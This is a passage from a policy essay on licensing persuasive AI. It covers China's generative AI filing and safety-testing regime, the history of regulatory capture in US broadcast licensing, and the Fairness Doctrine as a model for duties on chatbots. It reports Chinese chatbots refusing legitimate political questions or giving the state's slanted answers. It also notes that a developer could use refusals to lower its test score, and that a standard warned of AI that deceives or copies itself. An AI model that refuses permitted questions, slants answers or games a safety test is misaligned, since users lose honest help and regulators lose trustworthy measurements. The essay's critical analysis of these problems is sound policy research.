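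A provider had to assess its own security, or hire an outside firm to do so, before launching such a service. It had to repeat the assessment if its user base grew so much that its power over opinion changed, but the provisions set no numerical threshold like Germany's 20,000 simultaneous users. The assessment covered matters such as whether the company verified users' real identities, kept records of what they posted and could help the police. These checks concern the authorities' ability to trace people who use a service to organise, and have little to do with how persuasive the service is. The China Media Project thought the government wanted to prepare for shocks that new technologies might cause.

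China next issued rules for recommendation algorithms, such as those that rank posts in a feed. According to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a provider whose service had the same two properties had to file a description of its algorithm and a self-assessment within ten working days of starting the service. If the paperwork was complete, the regulator had to accept it within 30 working days. Formally, this was only record-keeping, because the provider could start the service before filing and officials had no stated ground for rejecting a complete application.

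Generative AI came under the system on 15 August 2023, when the Interim Measures took effect. In AGORA's English text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), Article 17 repeats the phrase without defining it and refers providers to the algorithm rules for the filing procedure. Universities and companies that develop AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and prohibits content that incites subversion, undermines national unity or harms the nation's image.

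### How a provider files

The actual procedure is much stricter than the algorithm rules suggest. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024, describes two filings. The original algorithm filing is largely a formality, but providers of public chatbots and image generators must also complete a harder one, which lawyers call the large-model filing. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

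The company first tests its own model and writes a safety report. It submits this with its user agreement, rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts on the unreleased service so officials can question the model themselves. Some lawyers said the CAC had outsourced these tests to other agencies. The CAC does not publish its questions, but everyone Bit Wise interviewed expected the content of the answers to matter most.

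If the officials are dissatisfied, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list, and the provider must display the model's name and filing number. The lawyers disagreed about some details, including whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded documents to Beijing, so practice may vary by province.

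Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators had turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's evidence supports Sheehan on public chatbots, because officials test them before launch and can keep them offline. Zhang's description fits the simpler algorithm filing better.

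The CAC publishes only successful filings, so it is hard to tell how many applicants the system keeps out. A company whose model does badly can always adjust it and try again, so it may spend a long time in the process without formally failing. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36Kr counted 305 models, about 45% of which had completed the filing. The rest had not necessarily failed, since 60 of the 305 came from research institutions that may never have planned a public launch.

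The wait has since become shorter, at least in Beijing. According to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a report on a city government press conference, the city reached that average by offering companies individual guidance. Two months is a tolerable delay for a new product, and China does not seem to require new approval for every update. Under the national safety standard, companies should repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, and neither the algorithm rules nor the Interim Measures set an expiry date for filings.

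Products built on an already filed model need only a simpler registration. For example, a travel company whose assistant uses such a model through an API, a connection between two programs, registers the product with its local cyberspace office. A company needs the full filing if it fine-tunes a model (trains it further) or runs its own copy, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide from the consultancy AppInChina.

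This division saves work, but it would control persuasion poorly. A product that changed only a filed model's instructions would seem to qualify for the lighter route, yet instructions alone turned Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot into an advocate.

The underlying model must also be officially accepted. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), CSET's translation of an earlier version of the safety standard, requires anyone building on another company's foundation model to use one that has been filed. This effectively rules out foreign models that have not been filed.

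### What the model must answer and refuse

The current standard took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included government institutes, universities, and companies whose own products are tested against it, such as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and DeepSeek. CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks in five groups.

| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting violence or obscenity |
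| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, gender or age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets |
| Other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, danger to health |
| Specialised services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine |

The company prepares at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups. Human testers ask the model at least 1,000 of these, and automated tools also check at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be free of every listed risk, so a model tested on 1,000 questions can pass with up to 100 bad answers.

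Testers also use two further sets of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. They draw at least 300 questions from each set. If they draw 300, the model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse and no more than 15 of those it should answer.

A general-purpose model must answer questions about China's political system, history, beliefs, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company cannot pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics. Since the answers must also avoid harming the national image, the easiest way to pass is probably to train the model to give an approved account of these subjects.

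A persuasion regulator could borrow the idea of testing both whether a model refuses the requests it should refuse and whether it answers the ones it should answer. If the test included legitimate political requests that the model had to answer, it would expose a developer that used refusals to lower its score.

The Chinese pass marks are precise, but they measure the content of answers, not their effect on readers. A persuasive chatbot and an unpersuasive one could get the same score if they avoided the same content. Covert manipulation is not among the 31 risks. The 2024 version advised providers to be cautious about AI that could deceive people or copy itself, but it set no pass mark for either danger.

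Sample questions give a better idea of what the authorities worry about. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, funded by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, examines a set that the standards committee appears to have written. One question, about using social media to promote democratisation in Taiwan, is listed under separatism and threats to national unity. The only question that mentions biological weapons is about accusing a country of developing them without specific evidence, and does not test whether the model would help someone make one.

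Companies must also keep a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and update it weekly. In an introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET questions whether the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

### How many services have filed

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) publishes running totals every few months. The latest run to the end of October and appear in its 20 November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The table compares them with earlier CAC totals reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and AppInChina's guide.

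| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filings roughly quadrupled in 22 months, while registrations rose ninefold. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications and the CAC accepted 133 filings, so most new entries now come through registration, the lighter route. This probably reduces the CAC's workload. In 2024 a lawyer told Bit Wise that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering full reviews only for high-risk models.

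These numbers are good evidence that a government can run pre-launch checks on more than a thousand AI services. But China had advantages other countries might lack, including a large internet regulator with provincial offices and companies long used to censoring online content. The numbers also do not help estimate the cost of persuasion experiments with voters.

The filing duty has not prevented a large industry from developing. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in those six months. Chinese models accounted for more than half of the tokens (pieces of text) that AI models processed worldwide in February 2026, according to *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026).

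The industry might still have grown faster without the filing requirement, but the effect of regulation is hard to isolate because Chinese governments have also supported AI companies with investment funds and cheap computing power. Bit Wise suggested that the requirement might lead some companies to sell to businesses instead of the public, or to launch abroad while they waited for approval at home. A list of successful filings cannot show how often this happens.

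### Enforcement

The formal penalties for failing to file are fairly mild. Under the algorithm rules, a provider can receive a warning and an order to correct the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, the fine is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000). The Interim Measures let officials suspend a service, which would worry a large company much more. For services based abroad, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures", which in practice can mean blocking access.

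The CAC also runs enforcement campaigns. In the first phase of one campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information, according to the July issue of *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly AI newsletter from the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所.

The 14,000 total covers all non-compliant products, not only unfiled services. But it is almost nine times the number of services and applications that had filed or registered by the end of June. Unless the CAC counts products differently in the two cases, most of these products cannot have been on its lists. The filing system may therefore control the prominent chatbots well while many smaller products operate outside it, at least until a campaign reaches them.

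### How Chinese models answer political questions

China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) reported that DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot are on the CAC's list of filed services. Researchers have found that leading Chinese models often refuse political questions or answer them with the government's position.

Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies in several languages. Some were models that other developers had built on Chinese ones. All showed some degree of what the Communist Party calls public opinion guidance, which includes both withholding information and choosing what people are told. Several chatbots produced answers calling well-documented accusations of human rights abuses in Xinjiang false.

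In one test, the researchers asked DeepSeek in English how to support anonymous groups in cross-border protests, and it refused. When they removed the word "anonymous", it gave a few suggestions and added that protesters must follow local laws and respect public order. Chinese authorities often cite violations of both when they detain protesters.

A model's slant can remain after developers remove its refusals. When DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, developers released altered versions that would answer forbidden questions, but testers found that many of the answers still followed official guidance. Wang describes a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 that repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government.

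The filing system is unlikely to be the only cause. Wang notes that Chinese national security and cybersecurity laws already restricted political speech, and companies would have reason to obey them even without a filing requirement. Colville and colleagues' study is also qualitative and did not compare filed models with similar unfiled Chinese models, so it cannot show how much difference filing makes.

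Still, a company must satisfy officials who test its chatbot for political content before offering it to the public in China. The filing system was justified by AI's power over public opinion, and it now approves chatbots that promote the government's view. It is unknown how many people's views they change, because these tests examined the models' answers and not their effect on users.

### Whether the trigger needs the censorship

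Article 17 of the Interim Measures determines which services must file, while Article 4 sets political limits on content that apply whether or not a service has to file. China could therefore abolish the filing duty and keep its censorship. Another country could in principle copy the filing duty but test for something else, such as whether a chatbot reveals that it is trying to persuade, or whether it argues equally well for and against a tax increase.

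Much of the filing system would suit those purposes, because features such as test accounts, displayed filing numbers and a lighter route for simple applications are not inherently political. The Chinese authorities, though, built them largely to control information. Asia Society's *China’s Emerging Approach to Regulating General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence* describes information control as the government's top priority and notes that providers have lighter pre-launch duties for other AI risks.

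The trigger would be harder to make neutral. "Social mobilization" can describe a riot, but it can also describe a peaceful march or the petitions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, both of which a democracy would usually regard as legitimate participation. A regulator told to guard against mobilization would have to decide which causes were dangerous, and officials would be tempted to start with those that threatened the government.

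A numerical threshold would avoid that choice, but it would not limit what officials could demand once a company had to file. To limit those demands, a law would need to confine the test to a short list of conditions that apply to all political views, such as disclosure of a persuasive purpose, and bar the regulator from adding others.

Applicants would also need a decision they could challenge. Chinese regulators can make a company retrain its model repeatedly without issuing a formal refusal, and the company has little way of knowing whether its competitors faced the same demands. In the United States, such an open-ended process would probably be unconstitutional under *Freedman v. Maryland*, even if none of the questions were political.

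## Who gets the licences, and the evidence on regulatory capture

A regulator that can refuse licences to some companies also protects the companies it licenses from competition. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry steers regulation towards its own interests and away from the public's. Critics warned of it as soon as AI companies began to propose licensing in 2023. The licensing of American broadcasters provides almost a century of evidence, although historians still disagree about who got what they wanted from it.

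### Why a company might want regulation

George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation for its own benefit. He reasoned that a company often gains more when the state keeps new firms out than when it pays subsidies, because subsidies attract new firms that claim a share. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In interstate trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling even though freight grew enormously and regulators received more than 5,000 applications each year.

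Regulation can also hold back a rival industry. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Stigler compared weight limits across states and found them stricter where railways depended on short hauls, the trade they were losing to trucks.

Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", although it became the standard reference for the idea. His theory also does not easily explain why regulation begins, because industries have often opposed new rules, as ProMarket (2021) noted. A rule can favour large firms even if it does some good. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives the examples of drug approval,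 which established companies can afford more easily than small innovators, and the Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010, after which many smaller banks left the market.

Stigler was willing to infer a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think this makes capture far too easy to find, since almost any rule leaves somebody better off. They want anyone who claims capture to state what the public interest requires, in a form that evidence could contradict, and to show that policy moved away from that and towards the industry's interests. The person making the claim should also show that the industry intended the change and did enough to cause an appreciable part of it.

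In an 1892 letter, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to become more sympathetic to the railways as it got older. Scholars and senators have quoted the letter as evidence of regulatory capture, but it is only one man's prediction.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the regulation's benefits without eliminating them. Later in the book, they write that most regulation is probably captured in the weak sense and they suspect strong capture is much rarer. The distinction affects the remedy, because a weakly captured agency is worth repairing. They admit that their demand for proof of intent may cause researchers to miss some real cases.

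### Radio in 1927 and 1928

Radio interference was a real problem in 1926. The Commerce Department assigned frequencies until a court ruled in April that it had no power to do so, and the acting attorney general agreed in July. By December about 75 new stations had gone on the air, and a similar number had moved to other frequencies, where they often drowned out other stations. Congress passed the Radio Act the following February.

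In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, Hazlett (1990) argues that interference does not explain why Congress chose to license stations in the public interest. In November 1926 an Illinois judge had protected the Chicago station WGN from a newcomer on a nearby frequency, because WGN had built up its audience first. Property rights of this kind could have ended the interference without letting officials choose the broadcasters.

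The large broadcasters wanted more than protection from interference. In 1925, before the chaos began, their new trade association asked Congress for a licensing test of public "convenience and necessity" that gave due consideration to existing stations. An industry conference that year voted down a proposal to widen the broadcast band by about half. In one of its first decisions, the new Federal Radio Commission also refused to widen the band. That left too many stations for the available frequencies, and one trade journal called for about 400 of them to close.

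Although the outcome looks like capture, it is hard to show that one industry captured the agency, because the agency did what almost everyone had asked for. *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics* (Moss and Lackow, 2008) found that every major interest group publicly opposed widening the band in 1927, and that broadcasters were divided. Listeners would have needed new sets to hear the extra stations. According to ProMarket, set makers also wanted regulation, partly because it reduced the risk that broadcasters would move to frequencies their sets could not receive.

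Hazlett also suggests that the Illinois ruling prompted Congress to act before private rights could become established. Twight, in *What congressmen knew and when they knew it*, found that the order of events contradicts this explanation, though she reports other evidence that politicians deliberately used the "chaos of the airwaves".

Lawmakers also had a motive directly relevant to persuasive AI. Moss and Fein (2003) argue in *Radio Regulation Revisited* that Congress rejected private ownership of frequencies mainly because it feared a few owners would dominate a medium with great power over public opinion. Herbert Hoover, then secretary of commerce, told a congressional hearing in 1924 that it was "inconceivable" that Americans would let radio fall under the control of any one group. Moss and Fein accept that the pursuit of profit may also have played a part.

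The networks benefited from the system, whatever Congress intended. After complaints that the South had too few stations, Congress ordered the commission in 1928 to share them fairly among five regions, and the commission rearranged frequencies across the country. The most valuable frequencies were clear channels, on which a single powerful station could reach a very wide area at night. Of the 24 clear-channel stations the commission created after the 1927 Act, 21 had ties to a network. If two stations had otherwise equal claims, the commission preferred the one with the longer record of continuous service. An AI regulator that gave credit for a record of safe operation would favour established companies in much the same way.

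The number of educational stations fell from 98 in 1927, or perhaps 13 percent of all stations, to 43 in 1933, or 7 percent, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Educational Radio to 1967*. The commission told the Senate that it had licensed 95 educational institutions between February 1927 and January 1932. Of these, 44 were still broadcasting, 23 had "voluntarily" transferred their licences to commercial owners, 18 had given up and 10 had lost their licences for cause.

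The campaigning bulletin Education by Radio disputed the word "voluntarily" in 1933. It cited WCAJ, a university station in Nebraska that had faced a challenge to its airtime from a commercial rival, WOW. Defending a case cost several thousand dollars, and even if the university won, the rules allowed WOW to bring another challenge soon afterwards. The university sold its rights for less than its broadcasting equipment was worth.

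However, the commission was only one cause of the decline. By the end of 1924, the Commerce Department had licensed 151 colleges and universities, so dozens had probably stopped broadcasting before the commission existed. In *Education's Own Stations*, Frost (1937) counted 202 licences granted to educational institutions between 1921 and 1936, but only several dozen of the stations survived. Current's *Tuning out education, Chapter 3* blames commercial competition, pressure from the commission, and the stations' own lack of resources and resourcefulness.

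Weak capture seems the fairest description. Listeners got the clearer reception they badly needed, but lost many educational stations that different rules might have saved. Intent is clear in a case like WOW's, but much less clear for the industry as a whole.

### Television and cable

The FCC faced a similar choice in 1952, when it ended a four-year freeze on new television stations. Its plan provided 2,053 channels in 1,291 communities and reserved 242 of them for education. Most of the channels were UHF, which few sets could receive at the time. Many large cities got three VHF channels or fewer, so a fourth network had little chance of reaching a national audience. DuMont, the smallest of the four networks, had proposed a plan with more VHF channels in the big cities. The network closed in 1956, and three commercial networks dominated American television until the 1980s.

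According to figures in Hazlett's article, the country's 492 commercial VHF licences brought their owners an estimated $847 million in extra profit in 1975 (in 1985 dollars), while 177 UHF licences brought in $11 million. That is about $1.7 million per VHF station and $63,000 per UHF station.

The plan was very profitable for the existing networks, but Stigler himself used television channels as an example of the limits on an industry's power. Spreading stations among many small communities did not maximise the industry's revenue, and he attributed that policy to outside pressure. Members of Congress liked to have a station in their own district. The loss to viewers is therefore easier to establish than the industry's intent.

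The evidence is stronger for cable. In 1966 the FCC stopped cable companies from bringing distant stations into the 100 largest television markets unless they first won a hearing, and it did not fully lift these limits until 1980. Broadcasters had lobbied for protection, and viewers lost channels they were willing to pay for. Interference could not justify the limits, because cable signals travel through a wire. The FCC did have a public reason, to protect free local stations, especially the weak UHF ones, although its own decisions in 1952 had caused much of that weakness.

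### Hearings, favours and auctions

When several applicants wanted the same frequency, the FCC held a comparative hearing and chose the one it thought would best serve the public. It considered, among other things, whether the owners lived locally, whether they would run the station themselves and what programmes they promised. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, describes these hearings as wasteful and highly political. The winner paid nothing for the licence and could later sell the station at a price that included the licence's value.

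Lyndon Johnson's family did well under this system. In 1943, when he was a congressman, his wife, Lady Bird, bought KTBC, a struggling radio station in Austin, Texas, for $17,500. The FCC approved the sale and soon let the station broadcast at night and on a better frequency. In 1952 the family's company obtained the licence for Austin's only VHF television channel, and the city had no other television station until 1965. Johnson denied using his influence, but his biographer Robert Caro described Johnson's close dealings with people at the FCC.

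Stigler's theory does not quite fit this case, because the favour went to a politician's family rather than to the industry. AI licensing would carry the same risk if officials could choose among applicants, since a president might want an ally to own a popular chatbot.

Congress allowed lotteries for some licences in 1981, and the FCC used them to award most of the early mobile phone licences. The FCC received almost 400,000 applications, many from firms that existed only on paper, with engineering plans mass-produced by "application mills". Hazlett estimates that applicants wasted between $500 million and $1 billion. At its first auction, in July 1994, the FCC sold ten licences in five days for $617 million, and total auction sales had passed $20 billion by April 1996.

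Hazlett argues that television and radio were left out of the first auctions partly because free licences gave politicians some influence over programmes. Congress extended auctions to new commercial stations in 1997, so Jamison's 2026 complaint that the FCC still ran "beauty contests" fits renewals better than new commercial licences.

Auctions work for radio frequencies because the main question is who will make the best use of them, and the highest bid is a reasonable guide to that. The highest bid would not be evidence that a persuasive AI system was safe. An auction might even favour the most dangerous system, since a company that sells influence can afford to pay more if its system is better at changing minds. The regulator would also have to limit the number of licences to hold an auction, creating the kind of artificial shortage that Stigler expected established firms to seek.

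### AI companies and licensing since 2023

Altman's 2023 testimony in favour of licensing was easy to criticise on Stigler's grounds, since OpenAI was then the best-known company that would need a licence. Microsoft, its largest investor, endorsed licensing for the most capable models the same month. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a framework under which an independent body would license the developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. Developers would have to test models before release and report incidents. The senators also asked for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the regulator's staff, evidently to guard against capture.

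Other people in the industry objected. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who testified beside Altman, wanted Congress to regulate risky uses of AI instead of the technology. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would leave a few companies in control. Meta was releasing the weights of its own models, so it had a commercial interest too. Gary Marcus, who supported a new agency, warned the senators that heavy requirements might keep out small companies without making anyone safer.

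By Carpenter and Moss's test, the case against Altman is weak. He asked for a licence that might have hindered his rivals, but he also said the rules should spare small companies and open-source projects. Congress passed no such law, so there is no public loss to measure. If OpenAI had wanted licensing as a barrier against competitors, it had given up on the idea by May 2025, when Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

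Capture can also produce too little regulation. Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials discuss, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. These informed opinions do not prove that capture has occurred, but they suggest that a company might find it more useful to shape the definition of "persuasion" than to ask for a licence.

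A dispute in October 2026 fits this pattern. Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not have needed a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

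The draft is good evidence that a company tried to shape the law that would govern it, as is normal in lobbying. It does not show that the attempt changed policy, and the most criticised provision can reasonably be defended. American courts already expect the government to bear the burden of proof when it licenses speech, so a persuasion licence might need a similar rule even if no company had asked for one. That defence is much weaker for a model that could help someone build a weapon.

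OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. In 2025 each spent about $3 million. The totals don't show what the companies asked for, but election spending suggests that they want different things. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes strict state rules on AI, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports AI safeguards. This division will make it harder for the industry to capture a regulator together, though one company could still do so alone.

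### How the design of a licence affects capture

Expensive tests are the most familiar way for a licence to favour large companies. At $10 a participant, a persuasion experiment with 13,000 people would cost $130,000. That would be a trivial expense for a leading AI company but a significant one for a start-up, particularly if it had to repeat the test after every major update. Delay and legal fees could do more harm than the test itself, as WCAJ discovered. The regulator could reduce the problem by running the tests and charging each company according to its revenue.

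The regulator's dependence on the companies' expertise is harder to fix. The developer knows the model best and controls access to the version from before safety training. Mark and Scher suggest drug approval as one template for AI, with the regulator involved at each stage of development. Officials would learn of problems earlier, but they would also spend years hearing the company's view of which risks matter, and some might hope to work for it later. Capture is a real danger but not an inevitable one, since Carpenter and Moss report that it is far from complete at the US drug regulator.

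Outside evaluators can help if the regulator chooses and pays them. If the company does, it can replace a strict evaluator with a more agreeable one, and the regulator may never learn why.

Granting licences automatically would remove much of the opportunity for favouritism. Every system that passed a published test would receive a licence by a fixed date, with no limit on the number of licences and no comparison between applicants. The Johnsons' connections would have helped them much less under such a rule. But companies would have more reason to lobby over the test, and few voters will follow an argument about prompts and control groups.

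A high threshold would spare most newcomers but leave the regulator dealing with perhaps five or six very large companies. So few companies would be easier to watch, as Altman argued, but they could also agree more easily on what to ask for. Small firms can have political influence too. Stigler found that when the government gave out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refineries got 11.4 percent of their daily needs and the largest 3.8 percent, so Congress might well protect an exemption for small developers. If the licensed companies later asked for a lower threshold, so that their smaller rivals needed licences too, that would be much better evidence of capture than their support for licensing in 2023.

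## Public-interest conditions on broadcasters and on AI answers

American broadcasters received free and often very profitable frequencies, and in return they accepted duties that newspapers never had. The best known was the Fairness Doctrine, which the FCC applied from 1949 to 1987. A licence for persuasive AI could carry similar duties, and American officials have already tried to impose some of them on chatbots without a licensing system.

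### What stations owed the public

In the early 1940s the FCC let a Boston station keep its licence after the owner promised to stop broadcasting editorials, as Hazlett and Sosa recount in *"Chilling" the Internet?* (1998). In 1949 the FCC changed course and allowed editorials, provided that stations also aired other views.

The FCC's *Fairness Report* (1985) sets out the fairness doctrine's two duties. A station had to cover controversial issues of vital importance to its community and give a reasonable opportunity for contrasting views on any controversial issue of public importance that it covered. It did not have to give those views equal time or air them in the same programme.

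The FCC rarely enforced the duty to cover issues. It presumed that stations complied, and it upheld only one complaint, in 1976, against a West Virginia radio station that had ignored strip mining.

The personal-attack rule applied when a station broadcast an attack on someone's honesty or character while discussing a controversial issue. The station had to tell the person within a week, supply a tape, transcript or summary, and offer time to reply. A related rule covered editorials about candidates. Both rules stayed in force after the fairness doctrine ended. In 2000, the D.C. Circuit ordered the FCC to abolish them because the agency had never ruled on requests to reconsider them (Magarian 2012).

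Equal time is a separate duty in the Communications Act and is still in force. If a station lets one candidate use its airtime, it must offer rivals for the same office an equal opportunity on the same terms. A candidate whose opponent bought a minute can buy a minute too, but cannot demand a free one. News programmes and news interviews are exempt. This exemption is central to the FCC's dispute with ABC over the talk show *The View*.

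### From a listener's letter to a ruling

The FCC did not monitor programmes for balance, so fairness cases began with complaints. According to Rowan's *Broadcast Fairness* (1984), staff immediately filed about half of the letters as needing no response. They answered about half of the rest with a five-page form explaining how to make a proper complaint, and most people who received it never wrote again.

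A complainant who persisted had to name the station, the issue, and the date and time of the broadcast, and summarise the views it had aired. They also had to explain why the issue was controversial and important, give grounds for believing that the station's other programmes had not carried contrasting views, and report whether the station had offered to air them. The evidence about other programmes must have been hard to collect for anyone who had not listened all week. If the case still looked strong, the FCC asked the station to reply.

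In the 1980 fiscal year, the FCC counted 10,301 fairness matters. It asked the station to respond in 28 and ruled against the station in six. The 10,301 figure exaggerates the number of serious complaints, because 80 to 90 percent of such complaints were telephone calls.

A successful complaint could change what people heard. In 1980 the San Francisco radio station KKHI ran 135 advertisements for a ballot measure to repeal rent control, and apparently nothing against it. After opponents complained, the FCC gave the station four days to answer and then found its answer inadequate. Within three weeks of the FCC's first letter, KKHI had given the opponents 42 free advertisements.

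Stations could lose a lot of money even when they won. KREM-TV in Spokane, Washington, spent at least $20,000 on lawyers in a case about its coverage of a bond issue for an international exposition. The case lasted 20 months, and the station's executives and journalists spent about 480 hours on it. The city's three television stations together reported profits of about $494,000 in 1972. NBC spent about $100,000 over four years defending a documentary on private pensions.

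The FCC could also refuse to renew a licence, although it almost never did so over fairness. In 1970 it refused to renew the licence of WXUR, a Pennsylvania station run by a conservative preacher, partly for fairness violations. The appeals court upheld the decision because the owners had misrepresented their plans. But even a remote threat of losing a licence was useful to complainants. The Public Media Center, which helped campaign groups get airtime, told the FCC that an implied challenge to renewal had made stations keener to negotiate. Presidents of both parties also saw that complaints could be useful, and their allies filed them against hostile broadcasters.

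### Whether the doctrine reduced debate

The FCC concluded in 1985 that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. A station that covered a controversy had to air other views, while one that ignored all but the most important issues ran almost no risk. Broadcasters supplied many examples. A California radio station cancelled a series on religious cults because it feared the cost of a complaint, and a Nebraska television station dropped announcements about inflation to avoid airing opposing ones. Supporters of a bottle-recycling measure in California demanded free time from any station that ran the beverage industry's advertisements, and two-thirds of the 500 stations they contacted refused the industry's advertisements.

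Much of this testimony came from broadcasters who wanted the doctrine repealed. Citizens' groups replied that the fear was exaggerated, because the FCC asked stations to answer so few complaints. The FCC responded that almost all stations bore the cost of negotiating with complainants and airing replies, even if they never faced a formal case.

The repeal of the Fairness Doctrine in 1987 provided a better test. Hazlett and Sosa (1997), in *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?*, examined the formats of American radio stations and found a clear break around that time, when informational formats began to gain on others. According to their 1998 article, news, talk and public affairs made up 4.3% of AM formats in 1975, 6.7% in 1987 and 27.6% in 1995. The share grew by about 0.2 percentage points a year before repeal and 2.6 points a year after. The FCC's relaxation of other radio rules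 in 1981 had little effect.

Repeal was probably only part of the cause of AM radio's shift to talk, though the timing suggests it played a role. FM sounds better and had overtaken AM in listening by 1979, which gave AM stations a reason to replace music with talk. Satellites also made it cheap to send one talk show to hundreds of stations, and Rush Limbaugh's national programme began in 1988. On FM, where the same doctrine had applied, the informational share rose only from 4.6% in 1975 to 7.4% in 1995. Hazlett and Sosa themselves allow for other causes, since they think repeal freed AM stations to exploit an advantage they already had in talk.

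Format figures also cannot show whether listeners heard more than one side, because a station that airs a single viewpoint all day counts the same as one that airs debates. In 2007 two left-leaning groups, the Center for American Progress and Free Press, studied 257 news and talk stations belonging to the five largest commercial owners and classified 91% of the weekday talk as conservative. They mainly blamed concentrated ownership, however, and thought the Fairness Doctrine had never been enough to ensure fair discussion.

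The defenders' best evidence is about access. The Public Media Center described an anti-nuclear group that complained about the largest station carrying the industry's advertisements. Within a day, every station that had run those advertisements was running the group's own for free. The FCC saw this as pressure on stations whose news coverage might already have been balanced. Voters heard from a side that had not paid for airtime, but the stations could no longer choose how to present it.

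### Due impartiality in Britain

British broadcasters still have a similar duty. The Communications Act 2003 requires "due impartiality" in television and radio news, and in television and national radio programmes about political controversy or current public policy. Ofcom, the media regulator, interprets "due" as appropriate to the subject and the type of programme, so a broadcaster does not have to give every view equal time or represent every argument.

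In 2024 Ofcom fined the channel GB News £100,000 over a programme in which the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, answered an audience's questions with too little challenge. GB News contested the decision. In February 2025 the High Court quashed two other findings against the channel, because Ofcom had wrongly treated a current-affairs show as a news programme under its rules on politicians as presenters. Regulators and courts could easily have similar disagreements about which chatbot answers count as political.

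British channels cover politics at length, so an impartiality rule need not drive controversy off the air. But Britain also bans political advertising on television and radio and has a large public broadcaster, the BBC, whose income does not depend on advertisers. An American commercial station had more to lose from giving away airtime.

### The same duties for a chatbot

| Duty on a station | Possible duty on a chatbot provider | Main difficulty |
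|---|---|---|
| Cover important public issues | Answer political questions instead of refusing them | Deciding which refusals are reasonable |
| Air contrasting views | Explain serious opposing views, or argue either side equally well on request | Users receive different answers |
| Offer a reply after a personal attack | Correct false claims about a person | The person rarely sees the conversation |
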